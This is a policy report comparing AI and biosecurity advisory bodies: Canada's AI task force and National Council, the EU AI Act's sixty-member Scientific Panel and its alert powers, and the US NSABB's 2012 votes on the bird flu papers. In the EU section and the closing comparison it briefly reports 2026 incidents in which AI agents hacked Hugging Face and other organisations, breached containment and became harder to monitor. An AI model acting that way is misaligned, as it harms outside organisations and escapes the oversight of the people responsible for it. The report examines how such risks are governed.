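Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, called the membership "skewed towards industry voices" in The Canadian Press' *Experts say Ottawa's new AI task force is skewed towards industry* (2025). The distribution of themes supports her criticism. Solomon defended the list by saying that it would never be perfect and that other Canadians could take part in a public consultation, which drew more than 11,000 submissions.

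In February 2026 the government published the task force members' recommendations, which came to nearly 350 pages, according to BetaKit. But the members had mostly written separate reports on their own subjects. Serving on the same task force did not make them weigh one another's arguments, and officials still had to decide what to do when the reports conflicted.

The resulting strategy, *AI for All*, came out in June 2026. It promises the Canadian institute $50 million for transparent evaluations of AI models, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. It also aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034.

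### The National Council on Artificial Intelligence

On 2 October 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a National Council on Artificial Intelligence to advise on how the strategy develops. *Prime Minister Carney launches new National Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists 13 members.

| Field of main post in October 2026 | Members |
|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | Ajay Agrawal (University of Toronto), Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal), Sanja Fidler (University of Toronto), Gillian Hadfield (Johns Hopkins University), Valérie Pisano (Mila) |
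| Investment | Ajay Agrawal (Intrepid Growth Partners), John Graham (CPP Investments), Jordan Jacobs (Radical Ventures) |
| Other business | Eric Lamarre (McKinsey), Michelle Zatlyn (Cloudflare) |
| Public office | Patrick Pichette (Digital Transformation Agency), Thomas Pitfield (Senate) |
| Listed by former post | Jody Thomas (national security adviser), Louis Vachon (head of the National Bank of Canada) |

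Agrawal appears twice because he is both a professor and an investor. Pichette had moved from Inovia to run the government's new digital agency, and is the only member the prime minister's office labels ex officio. The largest career group is finance and investment, with five of the 13 members: Agrawal, Graham, Jacobs, Pichette and Vachon.

Their expertise fits the first part of the council's remit, which is to speed up the use of AI, foster "national champions" and build computing infrastructure under Canadian control. Jacobs and Agrawal also have conflicts of interest, because both run funds that invest in AI companies, and government support for a national champion could make such companies more valuable. Bengio and Hadfield, who works on AI alignment and governance, are the obvious members to advise on the second part of the remit, which is to make AI safer and protect democracy.

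Carney's office promised "independent" advice, but he will help set the council's agenda, according to The Canadian Press' *Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role' in new AI* (2026). Pitfield, one of the council's members, used to be his principal secretary. Carney is more likely to act on the council's advice if he pays attention to its work, but his influence over the agenda and his former aide's membership make the council less likely to raise issues he would prefer to avoid.

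### Separate groups or one mixed board

A good argument for Canada's arrangement is that specialists can discuss a technical question without stopping to explain it. The Canadian institute depends on outside researchers more than its British counterpart does. It needs people who can tell whether a proposed method for testing AI would work, and a retailer's head of technology or a retired banker could add little to that discussion.

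Keeping business members and safety researchers in separate groups also keeps them from bargaining over their advice. Janssen expected the pressure to move quickly to come from business members. If they sat with the researchers, the two sides might settle on wording that both could tolerate, as may have happened with the Homeland Security board's unanimous framework. Separate groups can each give the minister a clear opinion.

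The main drawback is that the minister then has to reconcile the two groups' advice. Suppose the institute found a serious weakness in a Cohere model. The safety group could judge how bad the flaw was, and the Advisory Council could explain how a public warning would affect one of Canada's few large AI developers. Neither has a security official among its members to estimate whether a hostile state was likely to exploit the flaw. The experts on each question would not hear one another's objections, and officials with less expertise than any of them would have to combine their advice.

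Carney seems to have noticed the problem, because he wants the National Council to concentrate on areas where departments' mandates overlap. The council is the closest thing Canada has to a mixed board, with safety researchers, investors and a former national security adviser. But it advises on the national strategy, which gives high priority to growth and adoption, while the safety group still advises the institute. Bengio is the only person on both, so he is the only council member in a position to raise the safety group's concerns there.

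## The European Union's panel of sixty experts

Yoshua Bengio is also one of the 60 members of the European Union's Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office. The Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. For these models, it does much of what a national safety body does, although the Union is not a state, and it can also give orders. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a company's model, whereas Britain's Taskforce had to rely on companies to give access voluntarily.

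The AI Office may also need outside advisers more than the British institute does. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), fewer than the panel's sixty members.

Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, called the panel one of Europe's "most influential digital governance bodies" before it had any members. Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, based this assessment on the panel's rules, which give it more formal power than any other board described so far.

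### From the AI Act to the appointments

Article 68 of the AI Act creates the panel and lists its tasks. Members warn the AI Office about dangerous models, help develop tests, and advise on which models pose a "systemic risk", the act's term for dangers large enough to affect the whole Union. They can also help the national authorities that check AI products on the market.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps the panel at 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Qualified applicants who are not selected go on a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace any member it dismisses.

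The Commission opened applications on 16 June 2025 and closed them on 14 September, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). Applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience, and a record of research on AI or its effects. They also had to show expertise in at least one of eight fields:

- evaluating what models can do and how they affect people
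- methods of assessing risk
- technical safeguards
- misuse and harms from deployed models, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, manipulation, discrimination and threats to public health
- cyberattacks that use AI
- AI companies' own security, such as preventing the theft of a model
- dangers that emerge from the models themselves, such as deception
- measuring the computing power used to train a model

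The last field has legal consequences. The act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). A company that undercounts them could escape the strictest rules.

The call also covered discrimination and risks to fundamental rights. The AI Office enforces a law that protects fundamental rights, so it had good reason to include these topics.

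The Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026, eight and a half months after applications closed. The panel then nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Under the regulation, members vote on whom to recommend and the Commission makes the appointments.

### Limits by nationality

Citizens of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway must hold at least four-fifths of the seats, which is 48 out of 60. The list published by the European Commission includes 49 such citizens. None of these countries may have more than three members, and each should have at least one if a suitable person applied and the panel can still cover the necessary fields. All 27 EU countries have at least one member, but Liechtenstein has none. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have three each.

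The other 11 members include two each from Britain, Canada and the United States, and one each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine.

These limits are based on citizenship, which is a poor guide to where people work. Alessandro Abate counts as Italian but works at Oxford. Mantas Mazeika is Lithuanian and works for the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The members from Egypt and Ukraine work in Tübingen, a small university city in Germany, as does Michèle Finck, who fills Luxembourg's only seat. Germany therefore has three members by citizenship but several more by workplace. The rules do not limit how many members can come from one institution.

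Members serve as individuals and do not represent their countries. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, mistakenly described its ten members on the panel as "representing" countries such as Italy and Sweden, including one "representing China".

The rule on gender is less strict and sets no quota. If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one whose gender has fewer members on the panel.

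### Members by field

The table covers the 18 of 60 members whose positions appear in announcements by employers and research networks or in other public biographies, and sorts them by main field of work.

| Main field | Number | Members and posts |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and testing | 13 | Alessandro Abate (Oxford), Sahar Abdelnabi and Maksym Andriushchenko (ELLIS Institute Tübingen), Yoshua Bengio (Montréal), Sebastian Cygert (Gdańsk), Maarten de Rijke (Amsterdam), Javier Del Ser (Basque Country), Fredrik Heintz (Linköping), José Hernández-Orallo and Lorenzo Pacchiardi (Cambridge), Zhijing Jin (Toronto), Mantas Mazeika (Center for AI Safety), Matthias Samwald (Medical University of Vienna) |
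| Cybersecurity | 2 | Mario Fritz (CISPA), Vincent Lenders (Luxembourg) |
| Risk and governance | 1 | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (Cambridge) |
| Law | 1 | Michèle Finck (Tübingen) |
| Biosecurity | 1 | Jassi Pannu (Johns Hopkins) |

Seventeen of the 18, all except Mazeika, work at universities or public research institutes. This probably overstates the share of academics on the panel, because a university with a press office is more likely than a small non-profit to announce an appointment. But according to the Commission's summary, most of the 60 do work in academia, and the rest work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The Commission publishes biographies of all 60 members, which would allow a full count.

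### The doctors

Jassi Pannu is a qualified specialist in internal medicine who treated patients during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Jassi Pannu, MD*. She spent ten years at Stanford before joining the centre in 2025. She now leads research on AI and biosecurity, including ways to test the safety of AI models built for biology, according to *Jassi Pannu* from Biohub, a biomedical research organisation that lists her as a director. In December 2025 she gave evidence on AI and biosecurity to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

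The Commission did not explain individual choices in its announcement, but biosecurity is almost certainly why Pannu has a seat. Its call was for experts on biological risks from AI and did not mention a need for clinicians. Cassidy Nelson, the Australian member, also trained as a doctor and then moved into biosecurity policy, so the same reasoning applies to her. The GP on Britain's 2023 board was there to discuss patients and chatbots.

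Matthias Samwald could easily be misclassified because he works at a medical university. He is in its Institute of Artificial Intelligence, and he co-led the work on the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for AI developers, according to MedUni Vienna's *Matthias Samwald appointed to the EU AI Act’s scientific panel* (2026).

### Defence and security

Vincent Lenders has the clearest background in defence. He founded the Swiss defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus in 2019 and ran it until the end of July 2025, when he was due to leave for a chair in cybersecurity at the University of Luxembourg, according to the campus's *Founding director Dr. Vincent Lenders leaves CYD Campus* (2025). He was therefore already a professor when the Commission appointed him.

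Two other members work at security institutes, but as researchers. Mario Fritz is at CISPA, a German centre for information security. Sebastian Cygert divides his time between a university and NASK, a Polish state research institute that also runs a national team for responding to cyberattacks.

None of the 18 members in the table is a serving intelligence or defence official. The law would make it awkward to appoint one, because the official would have to promise not to take instructions from anyone, including their own minister. The director of GCHQ, by contrast, could join Britain's board while still working for the British government.

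The panel can still handle sensitive material, because its members must follow the Commission's rules on classified information. But they are unlikely to know what intelligence agencies know about hostile states' use of AI unless an agency tells them.

### People from AI companies and testing groups

To remain independent, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term. A provider here is anyone who develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. The rule would have excluded Joelle Pineau, who was still at Meta when she joined Canada's safety group.

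The ban does not cover former employees. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and Jacob Hilton was a researcher there. They know how a leading company makes decisions about safety, which few academics do. They may also still have friends at the company or own shares in it, which the rules address through disclosure. The application form asks about jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and research funding over the past five years, and about current investments above a set amount. Applicants must also disclose relevant interests of their spouse, children and parents.

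The panel's conflict-of-interest rules are less strict than the terms Ian Hogarth had to accept in Britain, but he chaired the body that did the testing, while a panel member has one of 60 votes. The Commission can also keep a member with a conflict of interest off a particular task.

Several members come from groups that test models, so they have done the kind of work that the AI Office now has to do. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR, which was called ARC Evals when it partnered with the British Taskforce in 2023.

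The ban is also harder to apply to experts from testing groups, which often need an agreement with an AI company to examine a model before its release. The European Commission ruled out applicants who were "in a contractual relationship with a provider", but these agreements are with the applicant's employer rather than the applicant. The regulation is also slightly looser than the call, since it refers to contracts that "could affect" a member's independence. Excluding everyone whose employer had such an agreement would have deprived the panel of some of its most experienced testers. With them on the panel, the Commission has to keep checking who works with whom.

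### Alerts and requests for information

The panel's main power is to issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office. It can do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in the Union or meets the legal test for systemic risk. An alert requires a simple majority of the panel, which is 31 votes when every seat is filled. Members can start work on an alert without a request from the AI Office.

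An alert must give reasons and name the facts behind it. Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to act. It can demand documents from the company, test the model or ask for changes, but it must first tell the AI Board, on which every EU country has a seat. It can also close the alert without acting.

The panel can still only advise, but if 31 members vote for an alert, the office must decide on it within two weeks. That is more than most American committees get under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. However, if the office asks the panel for more information, the two weeks begin only when that information arrives. The regulation does not require the office to explain why it closed an alert, nor does it require the Commission to publish alerts.

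The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a company. The rapporteur, the member who leads a task, makes the request and needs the backing of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information. The AI Office again has two weeks to decide. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons and report the decision to the AI Board. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task may see the information the company provides.

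The lower threshold makes sense, because a question harms a company less than a formal warning does. It also lets a minority pursue a worry that the majority doesn't share. But the Commission or the panel's secretariat appoints the rapporteur, and the AI Office and the Commission's research centre provide the secretariat. A minority that annoyed the AI Office might struggle to get its request started.

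The payment rules also discourage members from preparing alerts on their own initiative. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office has requested, but the regulation provides no fee for alerts that members initiate. A professor with a full-time job would have to investigate a model unpaid and then persuade 30 colleagues to support an alert.

### The special meeting of October 2026

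On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. In July an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic's agents had also broken into outside organisations. The agenda included whether people can still monitor what newer models are doing. It also covered recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

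Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, took part. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel afterwards contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked both companies to list every case in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relayed a report that the Commission had also asked about new models becoming harder to monitor, a topic that had been on the panel's agenda.

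This is better evidence of influence than anything on the public record for the British or Canadian groups. It is still limited, because the Commission has not published which questions came from the panel, and the AI Office might have asked most of them anyway. The panel probably did not use its formal power, since the Commission calls these the office's own requests and does not mention a vote. It may not have needed to, because that power matters most when the office doesn't want to ask.

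Virkkunen and some outside observers disagree about whether the law covers these incidents. On the day of the meeting, she said the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act applies to a model that escapes from a test. The act's duties fall mainly on companies that put a model on the EU market, and a model still being tested may not be on the market yet. If the act doesn't apply, 31 members could vote for an alert about an escaped model and the AI Office might still lack the authority to act on it.

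The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. Members discussed what their first work should cover in five areas: evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and social risks, CBRN risks, and loss of control. The Commission's account of that meeting does not mention any alerts.

### The Advisory Forum

Companies cannot send their employees to the panel, but they can join the 174-member Advisory Forum, which advises on the whole AI Act. The Forum is the closest this system has to a board that includes a security body, because ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is a permanent member.

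At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the Forum elected two co-chairs. Catarina Santos Nunes, an executive at the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata, represents commercial views, and Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office represents non-commercial views, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The Center's head in Washington sat on the Homeland Security board, which the Secretary chaired. Having two co-chairs guarantees that someone from outside the companies can also speak for the Forum, though it does not make the companies less powerful.

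Both bodies have a member from Tübingen. Finck joined the panel as an individual, while an institute for AI and law joined the Forum with Kristof Meding as its representative, according to the University of Tübingen's *Michèle Finck and the CZS Institute for AI and Law* (2026). The institute could presumably send a colleague if Meding left, but the Commission would have to find another expert to replace Finck, whose university would have no claim to the seat.

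Unlike the panel, the Forum has no right to issue alerts. It discusses broader subjects, and in November its members split into groups to talk about AI companions and AI agents. A group that large would have trouble examining a single model in detail, and few companies would share secrets with one that included their competitors.

Canada also keeps its researchers and its business advisers apart, but the European bodies at least share information. The panel's chair and vice-chair explained their work to the Forum on 16 November, and the chair and Lázaro Cabrera explained it to the AI Board two days later.

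### Delay

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not use its full investigative powers for another year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that, as of July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts in the meantime, partly to encourage companies to sign the voluntary code of practice.

The panel was meant to serve as a stopgap that year, but it did not exist for the first ten months.

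In the Commission's defence, applying the nationality rules and checking the interests of all 60 people takes time. An earlier panel would also have sent alerts to an office with few means of acting on them. But the Commission wrote the detailed rules itself, and it could have appointed a smaller group first, because the regulation sets no minimum size.

Criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement continued into the autumn (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). In November three non-profits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow up the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic with tests, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also wanted the Union to build the capacity to check companies' claims about their own models. The panel can help check these claims, but part-time advisers cannot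 make up for a shortage of staff.

### A small circle of experts

Many of the members already know one another. According to the University of Cambridge, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi work at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, and Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto used to work there. The centre is in the UK, which has left the EU, but five of the 60 members have links to it, including the chair, compared with ten who have links to ELLIS.

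If most members learned to think about AI risk in the same few places, they may share blind spots and agree too easily on which dangers matter. A simple majority would then offer little protection against a shared mistake.

The panel's membership partly reflects practical limits. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them have worked together because the field is young. The Commission also chose from applicants, so it could not appoint critics who did not apply. With sixty seats, the panel has more room for outsiders than Canada's safety group, which has ten. The panel can also invite others to hearings, and the Commission must publish the conclusions of those hearings.

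### Independence from the Commission

The rules protect the panel's independence from AI companies much more carefully than its independence from the Commission. The AI Office has appointed Abate, who is on the panel's list, as its Lead Scientific Adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. He therefore advises the office while belonging to a panel that is supposed to advise it independently. This doesn't break the ban on ties to providers, and it may be useful, since he can tell the office what the panel is worried about. But he might find it harder than other members to vote for an alert that implied the office had missed something.

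Samwald has a milder version of the same problem. The office uses the code of practice to judge whether companies are managing their risks, and he may have to advise on weaknesses in a chapter he helped to write. But he knows better than almost anyone what the chapter was meant to achieve, so excluding him would be a waste. The Commission could instead ask another member to lead any review of the code.

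Bengio might have to choose between the panel and his own organisation, LawZero, if it released an AI system in Europe during his term, because the act's definition of a provider includes non-profits and covers systems they give away. He would at least have to update his declaration of interests.

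## The US biosecurity board and the bird flu papers

When the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advised on the two bird flu papers in 2012, it published how its members voted and the losing side's reasons. None of the AI boards described so far has published how its members voted on a difficult question.

### Why the government created it

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and left American officials worried about what terrorists could learn from published biology. A committee chaired by Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology met from April 2002 to January 2003 to find ways to reduce the threat without holding back the life sciences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*. It focused on "dual-use" research, which has a legitimate purpose but could also help someone make a weapon.

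The government set up the NSABB in 2004, and its members were bound to face research that was both useful and dangerous. The Scientist's *New US board for biosecurity* reported that the board would rely on voluntary guidelines, not laws with penalties, and that Tommy Thompson, then health secretary, promised to protect open science as well as security.

### Who sits on it

The board belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whose research agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), runs it day to day. HHS's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity Charter* (2012), which the secretary renewed days after the bird flu votes, allowed up to 25 voting members and listed 25 fields of expertise, including virology, public health, veterinary medicine, bioethics, intelligence, law enforcement, scientific publishing and a "public perspective".

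The list gives fields that members' expertise "may include," so the secretary could leave out almost any of them. The one guaranteed seat went to a member of NIH's committee on genetic engineering.

The list covers medicine mainly through clinical infectious diseases, so a doctor would join for much the same reason as the biosecurity doctors on the European panel, not to speak for patients as the GP on Britain's board did. The National Biodefense Science Board, another American board, advises on health emergencies and must give one of its 13 voting seats to a practising health professional, such as a doctor or nurse, and another to an organisation for health care consumers, according to ASPR's *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)*.

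The NSABB's voting members cannot be full-time federal employees. They serve as individuals and need a security clearance of Secret or higher. Government officials also sit on the board as ex officio members without a vote. In 2012, 15 parts of the government could each have such a seat, including the Defense, Justice and State Departments and the intelligence agencies. The officials could therefore tell the board what their agencies knew but could not outvote the outsiders. Britain's 2023 board apparently did not make this distinction between officials and outside members.

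### The recommendation to withhold details

In autumn 2011 the board reviewed two manuscripts about H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted one to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to Nature. Both described altered viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu spreads among people.

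The board thought the research was important. It showed for the first time that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, and so could one day cause a pandemic. But members also feared that the details would let someone else make such a virus. In December they recommended that the journals publish the main findings but leave out those details.

This compromise needed a secure way to send the missing details to researchers and health officials with a good reason to see them. No such system existed, and months of discussion led to the conclusion that the government could not build one quickly, if at all. So by spring the board was close to having to choose between publishing and not publishing.

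Jim Sensenbrenner, a Republican congressman, asked the White House on 1 March why the board had considered the dangers only after the scientists had finished their experiments, according to CIDRAP News' *Details of H5N1 study spark queries from congressman, experts* (2012). The board later made the same point, writing that someone should identify such risks early in the research, and certainly before a manuscript is ready for publication.

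### The second votes

The World Health Organization held a technical meeting about the papers in February 2012. Participants saw data that were not public, and the two authors clarified their findings. The two then revised their manuscripts, and NIH asked the board to review them again.

The board met in closed session on 29 and 30 March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) describes how members read the revised papers, questioned both authors, and heard from flu experts, public health officials, journal editors and security specialists. Members also received a classified briefing.

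The members voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper once he had clarified some scientific points. They added that the paper should not include further information that would help someone build a highly dangerous airborne virus. If four members had changed sides, the board would have recommended against publication.

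The health secretary accepted the recommendations on 20 April, according to NIH's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May and Science published Fouchier's in June.

### Where the members disagreed

The board's report gives the reasons of both sides on Fouchier's paper.

| Question | Majority (12 members) | Minority (6 members) |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the paper? | No. The altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. | Yes. The viruses appeared to spread through the air and to be about as dangerous as the original strain. |
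| Would it help to protect public health? | Probably. It could improve the tracking of flu viruses and help officials choose and stockpile vaccines. | Not soon. Wild viruses might evolve differently, and looking for these mutations could distract from more important ones. |
| How much did international cooperation matter? | A great deal. Other countries might think the United States was withholding health information. | A great deal, but the benefits of publishing were still unlikely to arrive in full in the near term. |

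The board's members disagreed most sharply over the virology question of how dangerous Fouchier's viruses were. Both sides had read the same paper and questioned its author. In the report, the minority also argued from virology and public health, so the split was not simply between scientists who wanted openness and security people who wanted secrecy.

The few individual accounts support the same conclusion. Only two of the six dissenters are easy to identify: Michael Osterholm, who directed an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, and Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge. Although Osterholm was a public health specialist, he made the most detailed complaint about security. He thought the classified briefing had ignored the danger that irresponsible scientists might repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories, or that eco-terrorists might release a virus among pigs. He also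 doubted the public health benefits of the data. Experts at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and elsewhere had told him that, without major new resources, the data would not fundamentally change how affected countries tracked and controlled the disease.

Nobody could have predicted these arguments from his job title. But two dissenters are too few to show how members of each profession voted, and the report does not list who was on which side.

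It is also unclear whether the mix of members changed the result. The same board recommended withholding details in December and publishing them in March, after the papers and the other information before it had changed, so its range of expertise did not determine the answer by itself. A board of only flu researchers might have seen less reason to withhold anything in December, but that is a guess. The mix probably improved the argument more than it affected the result, because the minority challenged both the claimed health benefits and the estimate of the danger.

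### The complaint that NIH arranged the outcome

Two weeks after the meeting, someone leaked a six-page letter from Osterholm to Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy. He wrote that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He did not accuse anyone of a sinister motive. He thought officials had wanted a way out of an awkward situation more than a careful weighing of risks and benefits. Ehrlich said that his letter made "very valid points". (Osterholm's centre publishes CIDRAP News, though it also reported NIH's side at length.)

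He directed his complaint about conflicts of interest at the outside experts who told the board how easily other people could copy the experiments, not at the voting members. These experts did similar research, so the board's decision would affect their own work.

Patterson answered point by point in a letter of 25 April, which CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) summarises. She replied to the criticism about experts that the board's members were themselves specialists, chosen by the government for their impartial advice, and that they had discussed the risk of copying at length. This only partly answers the criticism, because a judge or a plant scientist on the board has to rely on someone else's view of what a laboratory can do, and it matters whether that person has a stake.

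Osterholm also complained that the board had heard from nobody involved in frontline work against H5N1. In response, Patterson pointed to an official from the Department of Agriculture and to the WHO's assistant director-general for health security. Osterholm had also called the classified briefing one of the most "useless" he had ever heard. Patterson could not discuss its contents, so outsiders cannot judge who is right, but she said that several agencies had given it and that many members had found it "thorough and helpful".

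Osterholm also said he had tried to get a group of senior flu experts invited, but Patterson said NIH had received no suggestions from him. She added that NIH had sent members the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and could find no comments from him.

NIH had its own stake because it had funded the research, as Collins (2012) acknowledged in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*. Under the charter, an NIH employee also prepared and approved every agenda. This does not prove that NIH steered the meeting, and six members voted against publication despite the agenda. But an agency in that position will struggle to refute the suspicion that it did, however fairly it behaves. NIH could have avoided much of the trouble by letting the board's chair choose some of the speakers.

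Finally, Osterholm expected the board to face the same problem again, because Fouchier had told the meeting about a further result that was not in his paper. He thought the board had "kicked the can down the road". Patterson replied that he was confusing the board's narrow task of judging two manuscripts with a wider question that needed international discussion. She was right that the task was narrow, but NIH had helped to make it so.

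### The board after 2012

In July 2014 HHS replaced a group of long-serving board members, including the virologist Michael Imperiale. NIH called the change routine and said it had already renewed their terms several times. Workers had just found forgotten vials of smallpox on NIH's campus, and Imperiale called it a "bizarre time to eliminate all institutional memory" (Begley and Morgan, 2014).

That autumn, soon after the new members joined, the government stopped funding some experiments that could make flu viruses and coronaviruses more dangerous, and it asked the board how to judge such work. In 2016 the board proposed the term "gain-of-function research of concern" for the small share of this research that needed extra oversight, according to *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

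The board also criticised its host, NIH. In 2023 its draft report found that NIH sent few projects for special review, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*. That review was secret, and almost nobody outside it knew who the reviewers were.

The board's formal position has since become stronger. A statute now requires it to exist, and the charter of April 2024 calls for expertise in biology, infectious diseases, public health, ethics and national security, which earlier wording made optional. Eight parts of the government must each have a non-voting representative on the board. However, HHS budgeted for the equivalent of only a fifth of a full-time post in 2024, down from four posts in 2012.

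The board survived the cuts of 2025, when HHS ended 75 of its 273 advisory committees. Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* does not list the board among those ended. HHS had named a new chair that January, Rachel Levinson, a research administrator at Arizona State University (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2025).

The board may have done little more than survive. When NIH's site was archived in September 2026, the board's official page, *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, listed no meeting after November 2024. The board's 2024 charter was due to expire in April 2026 unless HHS renewed it, and a search found no renewal notice. If the charter has lapsed, the board probably cannot meet, although the statute still requires there to be a board.

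The page also listed only five voting members out of a possible 25. Besides Levinson, they were a safety manager at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, a biomedical engineer, an immunologist, and the head of a New York hospital system's programme for dangerous infections. None had a medical degree or a job in a security agency. The 11 non-voting officials included two doctors, one of them from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and a policy adviser from the Defense Department. The board still combined science, medicine and security, but it relied mostly on the non-voting officials for the last two.

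### The 2026 policy and the move away from the board

A new body may take over the most important questions from the board. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) followed, and it creates a single body to review borderline proposals from all federal agencies before the research begins, which would answer Sensenbrenner's question of 2012.

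The body's planned membership resembles the NSABB's, with officials and experts in microbiology, clinical medicine, cybersecurity, ethics, law enforcement and national security, among other fields. The government must publish annual reports on the body's recommendations, and the body must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The conflict rule is stricter than a promise to recuse oneself, and it could be hard to meet in a field where most experts depend on federal grants.

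The body still only makes recommendations, and the funding agency decides. A Senate bill, the Risky Research Review Act, would have made such a board's decisions binding (U.S. Senate, *Senate Report 118-264*). Members of both chambers introduced similar bills in March 2025. Agencies had 90 days to set up the new body (Cobb 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). That deadline passed in October, and there is no public sign that the body exists.

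The policy doesn't mention the NSABB, but it affects the board's one direct link with AI, a working group on the risks of computer models in biology. The group had instructions to study how to test whether AI models can help with dangerous tasks, how to screen their users, and how to control access to them. It was working from a 2024 policy that the new one replaces, and the board's page lists no report from the group.

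The White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor the overlap between AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) explained that the policy bans purely computational research only if it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. At least for now, officials have therefore taken over a question that outside experts used to handle.

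### How far the comparison with AI goes

Every member of the NSABB could study the full, fixed text of the bird flu manuscripts, and in March 2012 the authors were there to answer questions. AI safety bodies often examine commercial models before release, for as long as the developer allows, and a model may behave differently from one test to the next. An advisory board would usually see only the testers' summary. Its members could debate whether the tests were good enough, but they could hardly check the results themselves the way the NSABB's virologists could.

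Biology also had safety rules developed over decades. Federal inspectors visited the laboratories, and the board found that both teams had worked under rigorous conditions, so it could concentrate on publication. An AI board can't assume that the testing is safe, since AI agents acted against real people and organisations during tests in 2026.

Governments also have less leverage over AI companies than over universities. A university that breaks the 2026 biology policy can lose federal research money for up to five years, but frontier developers don't depend on research grants. They could lose far more by delaying a model than a professor loses by delaying a paper.

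Access to some AI models is easier to control than access to the bird flu papers was. Nobody can recall a published paper, and in 2012 there was no practical way to show the details only to people who needed them. A company that runs a model on its own computers can limit it to approved users, watch how they use it and withdraw it later. The American system of "trusted partners" for models with strong hacking abilities is a version of the compromise that failed for bird flu. Such limits do not work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, so releasing one is much more like publishing a paper.

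Osterholm's complaint about the speakers applies almost unchanged to AI, where it may be more serious. Many of the people who best understand a frontier model work for its developer or a competitor. Even a board as diverse as the NSABB would have no independent account of what the model can do if it heard only from them.

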